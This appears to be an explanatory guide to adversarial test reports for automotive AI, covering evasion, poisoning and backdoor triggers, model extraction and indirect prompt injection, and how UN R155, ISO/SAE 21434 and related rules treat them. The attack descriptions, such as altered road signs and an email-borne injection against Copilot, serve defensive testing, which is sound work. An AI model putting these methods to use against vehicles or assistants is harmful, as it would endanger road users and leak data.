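# Adversarial test reports for automotive AI: scope, exploitability, limitations, remediation and retesting

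## What an adversarial test report is and who relies on it

An adversarial test report records a deliberate attempt to make a vehicle's artificial intelligence fail. The testers act as attackers, searching for inputs or conditions that make the system produce a wrong output and measuring how often and how easily this works. The report then describes how each weakness was corrected and retested. Each weakness, together with its evidence, ratings and later history, is called a finding.

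Carmakers need a separate report for adversarial testing because machine learning fails in ways that ordinary software does not. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues attribute the difference to where the rules come from. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a learned component follows implicit rules derived from statistical analysis of large amounts of data, and nobody can read those rules line by line to find a mistake. An attacker may also be able to exploit a learned component without touching the car's electronics, for example by painting on the road or putting a sticker on a sign.

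In an invented example, a camera function reads speed-limit signs and feeds the limit to the cruise control, which sets the car's speed to match. If somebody alters a sign so that the function outputs a higher limit, the car speeds up even though every part works as designed. An adversarial test is a deliberate search for such alterations. The system under test is the exact combination of model, software, hardware and vehicle configuration on which the testers ran the search.

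### The kinds of vehicle AI

The sign reader is part of perception, the software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the surroundings: lanes, signs, pedestrians, other vehicles and their speed. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception outputs go straight into planning and control with little or no human oversight, so later stages can amplify a wrong reading. In the example, the cruise control receives only a number, with no record of how the camera function arrived at it.

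End-to-end driving models skip most of these separate stages and map camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, directly to driving actions. Early ones such as DAVE2 and PilotNet date from 2016 and 2017. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also describe newer models, such as DriveVLM and CarLLaVA, that combine vision with language. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate output, such as a "speed limit" label, for a tester to inspect. In that case, the tester has to judge what the car does.

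Driver monitoring systems use a camera in the cabin to estimate whether the driver is awake and watching the road. The most likely attacker may be the driver, who wants to stop the system's alerts.

Voice assistants built on language models are another kind of target, and how much a successful attack matters depends on what the assistant can do. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the same attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an assistant with access to tools leak data or take an irreversible action. Their paper does not deal with vehicles, but the comparison applies to them too. An assistant that only explains the tyre-pressure light is a smaller concern than one that can unlock the doors, send messages or change the destination.

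### The classes of attack

For the names of the attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide the current reference, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. They give each class an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and a carmaker and a supplier who both quote the identifier have less room to misunderstand each other. (NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index of identifiers begins, so it is worth checking an identifier against the body of the text.)

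Evasion means altering a trained model's input at run time, without changing the model, so that it gives the wrong output. Dede and colleagues illustrate it with two experiments on a traffic-sign recognition model. In one, they altered every pixel of an image that showed two signs, and the model detected more than 100 signs with high confidence. In the other, they confined the change to a sticker-like patch on a "keep right" sign, and the model classified the sign as "priority road". Changing every pixel presumably requires access to the image on its way from the camera to the model, whereas anyone who can reach a real sign could in principle put a patch on it. However, a physical patch must keep working as distance, angle and light change.

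The criminal uses of evasion that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve face recognition and phishing pages, not cars. In the phishing case, researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A test campaign that tries only sophisticated attacks could therefore miss the ones people actually use. Of the 237 works that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues review, only 79 deal specifically with autonomous systems, and the other 158 come from general computer vision.

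Poisoning takes place earlier, during training. The attacker either inserts or modifies training examples (data poisoning) or changes the model's parameters (model poisoning). Backdoor poisoning should worry a tester most, because the model learns to associate a particular pattern, called the trigger, with a wrong answer. A sign reader with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and misread only the signs that carry the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. But in the cases they document, attackers exploited systems that operators kept updating with outside data, such as spam filters. A carmaker that retrains its sign reader on images from customers' cars would have a similar exposure, as would one that builds on a third party's pre-trained model.

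Model theft, which the taxonomy lists as model extraction, means recovering information about a model's structure or parameters, typically by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, attackers can't extract an exact copy, but a substitute that performs about as well can serve. Vassilev and colleagues treat extraction as often a step towards another attack, since attackers with a good substitute can develop an evasion attack on it in private and then use it against the real system. Owning the car helps because it gives attackers access to the hardware, and researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that runs them.

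In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page. The text can act as a command because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The user is often the victim. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. A car's assistant that summarises incoming messages handles the same kind of untrusted text.

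### Three activities that resemble adversarial testing

Ordinary robustness testing measures how well a system performs despite rain, glare, fog, dirt and worn signs when nobody is trying to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues, however, use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, and they exclude inaccuracy that occurs without an attacker from their scope. A supplier who calls a sign reader "robust" could mean either, so a buyer should ask which.

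Safety testing of the intended function is broader and checks whether the function is safe when nothing has broken but it isn't good enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance. Results from rain and glare tests can serve as evidence here. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not cybersecurity threats or feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. This distinction is hard to apply to driver monitoring. Glancing at a phone is foreseeable misuse, but rigging up something to fool the camera looks more like feature abuse, and an adversarial test should probably cover it.

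Adversarial testing most closely resembles conventional penetration testing. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines penetration testing as security testing that mimics real attacks to find ways past the security goals for a vehicle function. Taken literally, that definition would include much adversarial testing. In practice, conventional penetration testers target networks and control units (the computers that run individual vehicle functions), looking for a flaw in code, configuration or protocol that lets an intruder in. An adversarial test of the sign reader needs no intrusion, and its result is usually the proportion of runs in which the reader misread the sign. It usually doesn't identify a faulty line of code that an engineer could replace.

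The same failure can belong to any of these. Suppose the camera function outputs a speed limit higher than the one on the sign, and the car accelerates.

| Cause of the wrong limit | Class | Test that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun washes out the sign | Performance insufficiency, ISO 21448 | Robustness test |
| The sign has an extra panel that the specification never mentioned | Insufficient specification, ISO 21448 | Intended-function test |
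| Someone marks the sign so that cars misread it | Evasion attack, ISO/SAE 21434 | Adversarial test |
| Someone sends a false limit over the car's internal network | Conventional cyberattack, ISO/SAE 21434 | Penetration test |

Suppose a football supporter puts a club sticker on the sign, and it happens to have the same effect as the attacker's marking. The image, the misreading and the danger are the same as in the attack, but the error falls under ISO 21448 because nobody intended it. The likelihood of an accident like this depends on how often cars will meet such a sign, while the likelihood of an attack depends more on how hard it is to carry out, because the attacker chooses the place and time. An error that most drivers would never meet by chance still matters if someone can produce it at will. A finding can therefore belong to both the security team and the safety team, and testers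 who find a failure that a stray sticker could cause should pass it on.

### The vocabulary of threat analysis

A manufacturer needs to place an adversarial finding in its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the wider account of what could go wrong. The TARA's terms come from ISO/SAE 21434 and form a chain, which the sign reader can illustrate.

An asset is something of value that has a security property worth protecting. Here the asset is the speed limit sent to the cruise control, and the property is its integrity. A damage scenario is the harmful consequence for a road user, such as the car driving too fast and hitting a pedestrian. A threat scenario is the potential cause, here someone making the camera function deliver a false limit. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings the threat about. One threat can have several paths, so an attacker could cause a false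 limit by marking a sign or by poisoning the training data.

Attack feasibility describes how easy an attack path is to carry out, from very low to high. Impact estimates the harm in the damage scenario, from negligible to severe. The analyst combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

An attack path is defined as a set of deliberate actions, so low sun has no attack path, no feasibility rating and no place in the TARA. ISO/SAE also distinguish a weakness, which is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, from a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. For example, a sign reader has a weakness if stickers on a sign can make it misread the speed limit, and testers show that this is a vulnerability by demonstrating that a person can choose a sticker that produces the wrong limit.

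These definitions fit some of the newer attacks imperfectly. A damage scenario has to affect a road user, but model theft mainly harms the manufacturer, so it fits into the analysis most naturally as a step towards another attack. The standard's requirements also cover only the vehicle, although engineers can consider back-end servers. A voice assistant whose language model runs in a data centre is therefore partly out of scope, and the report has to state how the testers treated that part.

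### The parts of a finding

A finding has seven parts, and their order matters because each relies on what precedes it.

1. Conditions: the version of the system under test, the scene, the light, the speed, and what the attacker knew and could reach. Vassilev and colleagues note that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because researchers work from different assumptions and methods.
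2. Evidence: recordings, logs and the success rate, which is the share of runs in which the attack met a criterion that the testers had fixed in advance. Control runs, without the attack or with a harmless substitute, belong beside it.
3. Exploitability: how easily and how reliably an attacker could make the finding work against vehicles in use. The feasibility rating from the TARA feeds into this.
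4. Impact: the harm to road users if the attack succeeds.
5. Remedy: what the manufacturer changed, or its reasons for changing nothing.
6. Retest: what happened when testers repeated the original attack on the corrected system, and when they attacked it afresh with knowledge of the correction.
7. Status: whether the finding is open or closed, and who has accepted any residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the remedy.

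### The readers and their decisions

The engineer fixing the sign reader relies mostly on the test conditions and the evidence in the report. Without them, the engineer cannot reproduce the misreading, and so cannot decide whether the fix belongs in the training data, the model, or a check that compares the speed limit the camera reads with the one on the map.

The manager who releases the software uses the report to decide whether to release it, release it with restrictions, or wait. Exploitability, impact and status matter most to this decision. They also feed into what ISO/SAE call the cybersecurity case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. The decision applies only to the version the testers attacked. Dede and colleagues want security assessments repeated throughout a system's life, since models change as they learn from new data and as manufacturers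 update them.

A carmaker that buys the sign reader from a supplier has to decide whether to accept it, often without having seen the training data. The supplier may also have tested only the camera's output and not how the car reacts to it. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the customer and supplier divide cybersecurity work in a cybersecurity interface agreement, which is a sensible place to specify who runs which adversarial tests and who hands over the recordings.

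An approval authority decides whether a vehicle type may go on sale. It treats the report as evidence for the manufacturer's claims, and its legal duties in doing so vary by market. Its staff need to see which claims are supported by tests and which by argument.

The last reader may be an investigator who turns to the report years later, after a crash, to establish whether the manufacturer knew of the weakness, what it did about it, and whether the car was running the corrected software. By then the testers may have changed jobs and the test vehicle may have been scrapped, so the investigator needs the dates, version numbers and superseded ratings that other readers see as clutter.

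## What regulations and standards ask the report to show

An approval authority in Europe would read an adversarial test report as evidence under UN Regulation No. 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, test their security measures and document the results, though it doesn't specifically require them to attack a vehicle's AI. The report can supply part of the evidence that a manufacturer has met these duties, provided its authors know which duty each part serves.

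### UN Regulation 155

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), includes every amendment up to Supplement 3, which took effect on 10 January 2025. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation has applied in the EU since July 2022 for new types of car and since July 2024 for existing ones. The agency also describes the regulation as audit-based, with its staff assessing the manufacturer's management system and interviewing the people involved. The regulation sets no pass mark for a sign reader, such as a maximum number of misread signs.

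A manufacturer has three duties that are relevant to an adversarial test. It must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that covers all the threats listed in the regulation's Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk" (paragraph 7.3.3). It must protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified (paragraph 7.3.4). It must then test enough before approval to verify that its security measures are effective (paragraph 7.3.6).

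The testing duty in paragraph 7.3.6 covers only measures that already exist. If the sign reader has a check that compares the camera's speed limit with the one on the map, the manufacturer must test whether this check stops a false limit. But if nobody thought of altered signs, there is no measure against them, and the paragraph requires no test. So the exploratory part of an adversarial test, which looks for unforeseen weaknesses, mainly serves the risk assessment.

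The approval authority, or the technical service it designates, checks the manufacturer's documents, including the risk assessment, test results and mitigations. It must also test a vehicle of the type, alone or with the manufacturer, to verify that the documented measures are in place. These tests are done by sampling, with a focus on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so an evasion attack that the manufacturer has underrated is less likely to be tested.

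The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment was not exhaustive, if the manufacturer did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or if its testing was insufficient. It must also refuse if it has not received enough information to assess the vehicle. Information could easily be lacking for AI, since the supplier of a sign reader may regard the model and its training data as trade secrets. Paragraph 3.2.2 still requires the manufacturer or supplier to provide enough information for the checks, and the authority to keep it confidential.

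The application for approval includes an information document whose items include the outcome of the risk assessment (9.4), the mitigations and how they address the risks (9.5), and the tests and their outcome (9.7). The authority receives this formal package, while the manufacturer may keep additional material on its own premises, open for inspection. The manufacturer could sensibly put the findings and success rates in the package and keep the recordings of individual runs on its premises.

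After approval, the manufacturer must confirm to the authority at least once a year that its mitigations are still effective. It must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can then ask the technical service for a further test report.

### Attacks on AI and the Annex 5 list of threats

Part A of Annex 5 is the baseline list of threats and attack methods. No entry names an attack on an AI model, although some come fairly close.

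| Attack | Nearest entry in Annex 5 | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 32.1, manipulating the information a sensor collects; 16.3, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Any mention of altered objects on the road |
| Poisoning | 27.1, hardware or software engineered to enable an attack; 1.1, abuse of privileges by staff with access to back-end servers | Any mention of training data |
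| Model theft | 19.1, extracting proprietary software from the vehicle | Reconstruction of a model from its outputs |
| Indirect prompt injection | 11, received messages with malicious content | Text that a language model could take as a command |

The regulation's text doesn't settle whether it covers altered signs, but the more convincing reading is that it does. The strongest support is entry 32.1, which gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes no software and gives nobody access to the car's network, but it falsifies what the sensor measures. An altered sign does much the same to a camera, except that the attacker doesn't have to touch the car. The words "any other relevant risk" also support this reading. The argument against it is that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components",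 and paint on a sign leaves every component untouched.

For entry 32.1, Annex 5 lists preventing and detecting unauthorised access as the mitigation, which is useless against an attacker who never needs access. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. That fits the sign reader much better, and the map check would be an example. In any case, paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate mitigation where a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

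An authority has an explicit ground for refusal if a manufacturer ignores a threat that Annex 5 names. Annex 5 does not name evasion attacks, so if the manufacturer ignores them, the authority will probably notice only if its staff know enough about machine learning to ask. A risk missing from the assessment also gets no mitigation, so the manufacturer has no measure to test and the authority has none to sample.

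Testers should therefore check that the TARA has an entry for every class of attack in the report, including any that the analysts considered negligible. Each entry can cite the nearest item in Annex 5, but it should also cite paragraph 7.3.3, so that its inclusion doesn't depend on a broad reading of an example about gearboxes.

Changes under way at the UN seem unlikely to close the gap soon. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft Supplement 4, which goes to a vote in March 2027. The draft clarifies the regulation's scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The UK proposed additions to Annex 5 in April 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs describes them as conventional threats, such as spoofed messages and code injection, that could reach an automated vehicle through the company operating it. GlobalAutoRegs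 also reports that a separate UN group working on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. So far the group has been compiling literature, definitions and use cases.

### The interpretation document and Italy's model report

The UN publishes an interpretation document that explains what evidence could satisfy each paragraph of Regulation 155. Italy's transport ministry builds on it in its guidelines for the approval process, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). For the testing duty in paragraph 7.3.6, the suggested evidence covers four points:

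- what the manufacturer tested and why, including what would count as success
- which method it used and why, possibly with the extent and effort of the testing
- who performed the tests and why, with any relevant qualifications
- confirmation of a successful outcome, possibly with the pass/fail criteria and the result

An adversarial test report can cover all four, but the word "successful" is ambiguous. When an altered sign fools the sign reader, the attack has succeeded and the security measure has failed. "12 successful tests" could therefore mean that the attack worked 12 times or that the measure held 12 times, so it is better to write that the measure held or that the attack met its criterion.

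The ministry also wants the results to be valid at the time of approval. If the supplier retrains the sign reader after the tests, the manufacturer has to show that the results still apply to the new version. (The guidelines rely on the June 2022 version of the interpretation document. The UN's vehicle forum had another amendment on its agenda in June 2024, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an amendment to the Interpretation Document* (2024), so a manufacturer should check the latest version.)

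In Italy, the technical service chooses which of the manufacturer's physical tests to repeat, based on the risk analysis and the earlier results. It supervises the repeated tests at the manufacturer's site or an accredited laboratory. The guidelines allow at most two days for this, which may be enough to show the car a few altered signs again but is hardly enough to search for new attacks. The technical service therefore depends on records that let it pick the most informative tests and reproduce their conditions.

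Annex 5 to the guidelines, which is unrelated to the regulation's Annex 5, is a template for the technical service's own report. The table goes through the template's fields, then lists the parts of an adversarial finding that have no field in the template.

| Field | Does an adversarial finding fit? |
|---|---|
| Report number, application date, place and date of tests, laboratory | Yes |
| Make, type, trade name, category, manufacturer, vehicles of the same type | Partly: identifies the vehicle but not the AI model |
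| Vehicle characteristics, by reference to the information document | Partly: depends on how much that document contains about the AI |
| Worst-case configuration and how the parties found it | Partly: covers vehicle variants, but not the worst light, distance or angle |
| Test methods other than the prescribed ones | Yes: the adversarial method can go here |
| Sampling, with identification and description of what the testers examined | Partly: no separate line for model version or training data |
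| Scores for paragraphs 7.3.1 to 7.3.8, each with a reference to an annex | Partly: the full adversarial report can be an annex |
| Total and average score | No |
| Photographs, or screen prints for virtual tests | Yes, though a still image may not show an unstable misreading |
| Observations | Yes, as free text |
| Overall conclusion, opinions and interpretations | Partly: the conclusion concerns the vehicle type, not a single finding |
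| Completion date and signatures | Yes |
| *Attacker's knowledge and access* | Missing |
| *Success criterion, success rate and control runs* | Missing |
| *Feasibility, impact and risk value of each finding* | Missing |
| *Limitations* | Missing |
| *Remedy, retest result and residual risk* | Missing |

The gaps are understandable because the form has to cover all of a vehicle's cybersecurity in a few pages. The row for paragraph 7.3.6 has space to reference an annex, and an adversarial test report naturally belongs there. The rows for paragraphs 7.3.3 and 7.3.4 should also refer to the report, since its findings affect the risk assessment and the choice of mitigations.

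The scoring is a bigger problem. The technical service gives each of the eight paragraphs a 2, a 1 or a 0. A vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7, there are no zeros, and the repeated physical tests are satisfactory. If all eight paragraphs are scored, a vehicle can pass with two scores of 1. Because a 1 can mean that something exists but is incomplete or undocumented, a manufacturer could pass with incomplete testing. A pass on this form is therefore weak evidence that anybody tested the sign reader thoroughly, and a reader has to open the annex to find out.

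The lack of a field for the software version matters more for AI than for most components. Regulation 155 defines a vehicle type by the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of its electronic architecture and external interfaces. A retrained sign reader can behave quite differently while all of these stay the same. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum considered a proposal for manufacturers to supply software versions and system parameters that uniquely identify the tested configuration, which the technical service would append to the test report (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3*, 2025). The adversarial test report should include this information whether or not the proposal is adopted.

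### Verification, validation and vulnerabilities in ISO/SAE 21434

The Vehicle Certification Agency considers the requirements of Regulation 155 a close match for those of ISO/SAE 21434, and the Italian guidelines accept two of the standard's documents as evidence of testing.

The integration and verification report shows whether a component meets its cybersecurity specification, for example whether the sign reader rejects a limit that contradicts the map. The validation report shows whether the cybersecurity goals are adequate and whether the vehicle as a whole achieves them. If the goal is that no outsider can make the car exceed the real speed limit, a sign reader could pass verification while the car fails validation, perhaps because the map is out of date. An adversarial test of the camera function alone mainly supports verification, so the carmaker also needs tests of the whole car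 for validation.

The standard treats vulnerability management as a continuing activity. The organisation monitors sources of security information, evaluates events and analyses the weaknesses it finds. It has to give a reason if it decides that a weakness is not a vulnerability, and otherwise has to manage the risk until no unreasonable risk remains. These requirements apply both to adversarial findings from the manufacturer's own testers and to one from a researcher three years after the car went on sale.

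None of this specifies how many altered signs to try, or at what success rate a sign reader fails. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, a presentation on the follow-up work to the standard, Wooderson (2025) calls the standard's verification and validation requirements "very high-level". He doesn't explain the remark, but the requirements are probably high-level because the standard is so broad. ISO/SAE wrote it for electrical and electronic systems throughout the vehicle and mandated no specific technologies or solutions. A fixed number of test runs suited to a sign reader would not suit a door lock. Wooderson describes the standard as inherently flexible and applicable to the whole supply chain, which he says makes a single scale of rigour hard to standardise.

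Because of this flexibility, two suppliers can both conform to the standard after very different amounts of testing. *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity*, by Roberts and colleagues, notes that Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 focus mainly on fitting risk management into vehicle development, but it describes verification and validation testing as a key way to measure whether that risk management works. A carmaker that wants a certain amount of adversarial testing from its supplier should therefore specify that amount in the contract rather than ask only for conformity with the standard.

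Standards bodies are producing more detailed guidance, but only one of the three documents has been issued:

- SAE J3322, on methods for testing, verification and validation, is a 90-page information report. SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025) came out in May 2025.
- ISO/SAE TR 8477 will give guidance on verification and validation and refer to J3322 for methods. It will contain no requirements. In December 2025 Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, still lists it as a project.
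- ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will cover cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. Wooderson expected it in the same quarter. The catalogue entry in DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists a July 2026 edition as a draft.

A report that uses PAS 8475 should therefore give the date of the draft, as the definitions may still change.

### Targeted attack feasibility

Targeted attack feasibility is probably the most useful new idea in PAS 8475 for someone who commissions an adversarial test. It is the attack feasibility rating that an item or component should have after the manufacturer or supplier has added security controls. ISO/SAE 21434 includes attack feasibility ratings but no target for them. Wooderson describes the target as a way to specify the "strength" of a control, meant to help customers and suppliers communicate.

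In a hypothetical case, the carmaker's TARA rates the feasibility of altering a sign as high, and the carmaker asks the supplier for a control that brings the rating down to low. The supplier adds the map check, and testers then attack the sign reader with the check switched on. If they find an alteration that still works and that anyone could make in a few minutes, the rating stays high. If every working attack they find takes an expert weeks of preparation and special equipment, the supplier can argue for the lower rating. The carmaker can judge either result without knowing how the model works.

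Wooderson describes the target as the desired rating, while the *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) from GlobalPlatform, an industry association, calls it the expected rating. An expected rating could be just the supplier's forecast, so a contract should make clear that the supplier has to reach it. Both presentations place the concept in an informative annex, so a supplier can conform to the document without using it.

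A target rating also doesn't capture everything an adversarial test measures. A control might halve the attack's success rate without making the attack any harder to prepare. The feasibility rating could then stay the same even though the car is somewhat safer, so the report should give the success rate as well.

Cybersecurity assurance levels, the other subject of PAS 8475, describe how rigorously an organisation does its cybersecurity work. GlobalPlatform lists three levels in the draft (basic, intermediate and advanced) and four factors (the activities, their depth, their formality and their independence). The level depends on the impact of the threat and on the attack vector (the route by which an attacker reaches the target). A high assurance level doesn't imply a strong control, because thorough testing can show that a control is weak.

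### ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses how a learned component can fail and how a manufacturer can argue that it is safe enough, which the cybersecurity documents leave out. It covers safety requirements for the AI, its data, verification and validation, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. It doesn't replace ISO/SAE 21434, because it deals with safety rather than defence against attackers. But it is relevant when the cause of an adversarial finding is in the training data. If the sign reader fails on altered signs because it has seen too few dirty or damaged ones, the engineers can use the same evidence for the safety argument and the cybersecurity case.

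The EU's AI Act applies to type-approved cars only indirectly. Section B of its Annex I lists the EU's two main regulations on vehicle approval, 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems in products under those regulations from nearly all of the Act, including the duties of companies that provide them. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 amend the two regulations to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts certain further rules under them for AI that serves as a safety component.

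One of these requirements, in Article 15, calls for measures, where appropriate, against attacks that Annex 5 of Regulation 155 does not name: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. However, the Commission, not the carmaker, must take this requirement into account, and taking it into account is a weaker duty than applying it. A carmaker could sensibly use Article 15 as a checklist for its adversarial tests, since future vehicle rules may draw on it. But it should not present the report as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because Article 15 does not apply directly to the sign reader.

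This describes the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, so a report that relies on these articles should cite the consolidated text and its date. The exclusion covers only high-risk systems. A voice assistant that is not a safety component may still fall under other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

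### China and the United States

China's GB 44495-2024 is a mandatory national standard that has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. This gives carmakers a clearer idea of what to test than Regulation 155 does, but an altered road sign does not clearly fit any of those four categories.

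The United States has no type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, is voluntary guidance, but it is more relevant to the sign reader than Regulation 155 is. NHTSA says manufacturers should consider sensor attacks such as modified road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. It also recommends that manufacturers analyze every vulnerability found in testing and record how they dealt with it and why. Most parts of a finding would fit under that recommendation.

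| Source | Legal force | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding for type approval where it applies | Risk assessment, mitigations, tests and their outcome |
| UN interpretation document | Guidance | What the manufacturer tested, how, by whom, and with what result |
| Italian guidelines | The Italian authority's procedure | Scores for eight paragraphs, with supporting annexes |
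| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Verification report, validation report, vulnerability analysis |
| SAE J3322 | Voluntary; issued May 2025 | None of its own; describes test methods |
| ISO/SAE TR 8477 | Not yet issued; will be guidance only | None of its own; will guide verification and validation |
| ISO/SAE PAS 8475 | Draft | Rigour of the work and, optionally, a target rating for attack feasibility |
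| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety argument for the AI, with evidence on data and performance |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but reaches safety components in cars only through future vehicle rules | None directly; Article 15 can serve as a checklist |
| GB 44495-2024 | Mandatory in China | Management system and results of specified tests |
| NHTSA best practices | Voluntary | Analysis of each vulnerability and reasons for its treatment |

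## Setting the scope: the system, the attacker and the conditions

The scope of an adversarial test states which system the testers attack, what kind of attacker they imitate and under what conditions they work. The carmaker and the testers agree on it in writing before the first run. A good scope is exact enough for a second team to set up the same test without the first team's help. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar standard to threat analysis, which it calls repeatable if different experts arrive at the same list of threats. In an adversarial test, a second team will probably find different attacks because the search depends partly on ingenuity and luck, but the scope should let that team decide whether any attack it finds would have counted.

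### The system under test

A threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 begins with an item definition. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, this document covers the component's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and operating environment. Testers can start from it but may need a different boundary. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, draw the boundary of a vision system around the sensors, the software that interprets their data, and the interfaces that pass the result to planning and control. On that definition, the sign reader ends at the message containing the speed limit. A carmaker that wants to know whether the car actually speeds up has to extend the boundary to include the cruise control.

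Inside the boundary, the scope has to identify everything that could change the result:

- The model, by version and checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the file does). A supplier could retrain the model and leave the version number alone.
- The software around the model, which prepares the images and decides how many consistent readings it needs before it reports a limit.
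- The calibration, meaning the stored values for the camera's position and angle. These differ from car to car, and a workshop may reset them after replacing a windscreen.
- The sensors, by part number. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack on sign recognition that depends on how the camera's shutter records an image, so a result from one camera may not hold for another.
- The control unit, by hardware revision, since a smaller chip may run a compressed version of the same model.
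- The market variant, because road signs and map data differ between countries.
- The fallback functions that were active, such as a check against the map or a warning to the driver.

Differences that look minor on this list can change the result. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, analysed the same threat, an attacker disabling the door control, in two cars where the attack would follow the same route through the network. One car had an outdated encryption library with a known flaw. The other had a newer library but also a debug port that the first lacked. Penetration tests confirmed a different working attack on each car, with a risk value of 3 for the first and 4 for the second. The component's name and its place in the network would not have been enough to tell the two systems apart.

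Experienced people make this mistake too. Yang and colleagues had human experts draw their own attack trees (diagrams that break an attack into steps) for the same systems. Some experts included components that didn't exist, and some treated the two cars so similarly that they missed the debug port. A reviewer can check the test plan against a written list of components.

UN rules may eventually require part of this list. In September 2025, GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, received proposal GRVA-23-28. GlobalAutoRegs summarises it as asking that test reports identify the specific software installed on the vehicles used for compliance testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that GRVA forwarded the proposal to the UN's vehicle forum. In November 2025, GlobalAutoRegs reports, the forum unanimously adopted the proposal's clause on identifying the tested configuration, which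 covers both hardware and software.

However, the forum put the clause in a general resolution, R.E.3, and each regulation still has to incorporate it. A package introduced at GRVA in September 2026 would add it to 13 regulations, including Regulation 155 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130*). But the expert group responsible has decided to remove the amendments to Regulation 155 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*), and GRVA has only asked for a revised text for its next session. The carmakers' association OICA is sceptical about adding software identification to every regulation. It argued in February 2026 that this could create a circular reference to Regulation 156, which covers software updates (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026). So a carmaker that wants this information in an adversarial test report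 for Regulation 155 should ask for it in the contract with the testers.

### The attacker

The scope should state the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, access to equipment, means of influencing the car, and budget. A description such as "a skilled attacker" is too vague for a second team to follow.

The attacker's goal determines what the testers look for. An attacker who wants the car to speed up needs the sign reader to output a higher limit. One who wants to cause a rear-end collision might need it to output a much lower limit, so that the cruise control slows the car without warning. An alteration that achieves one of these goals may be useless for the other.

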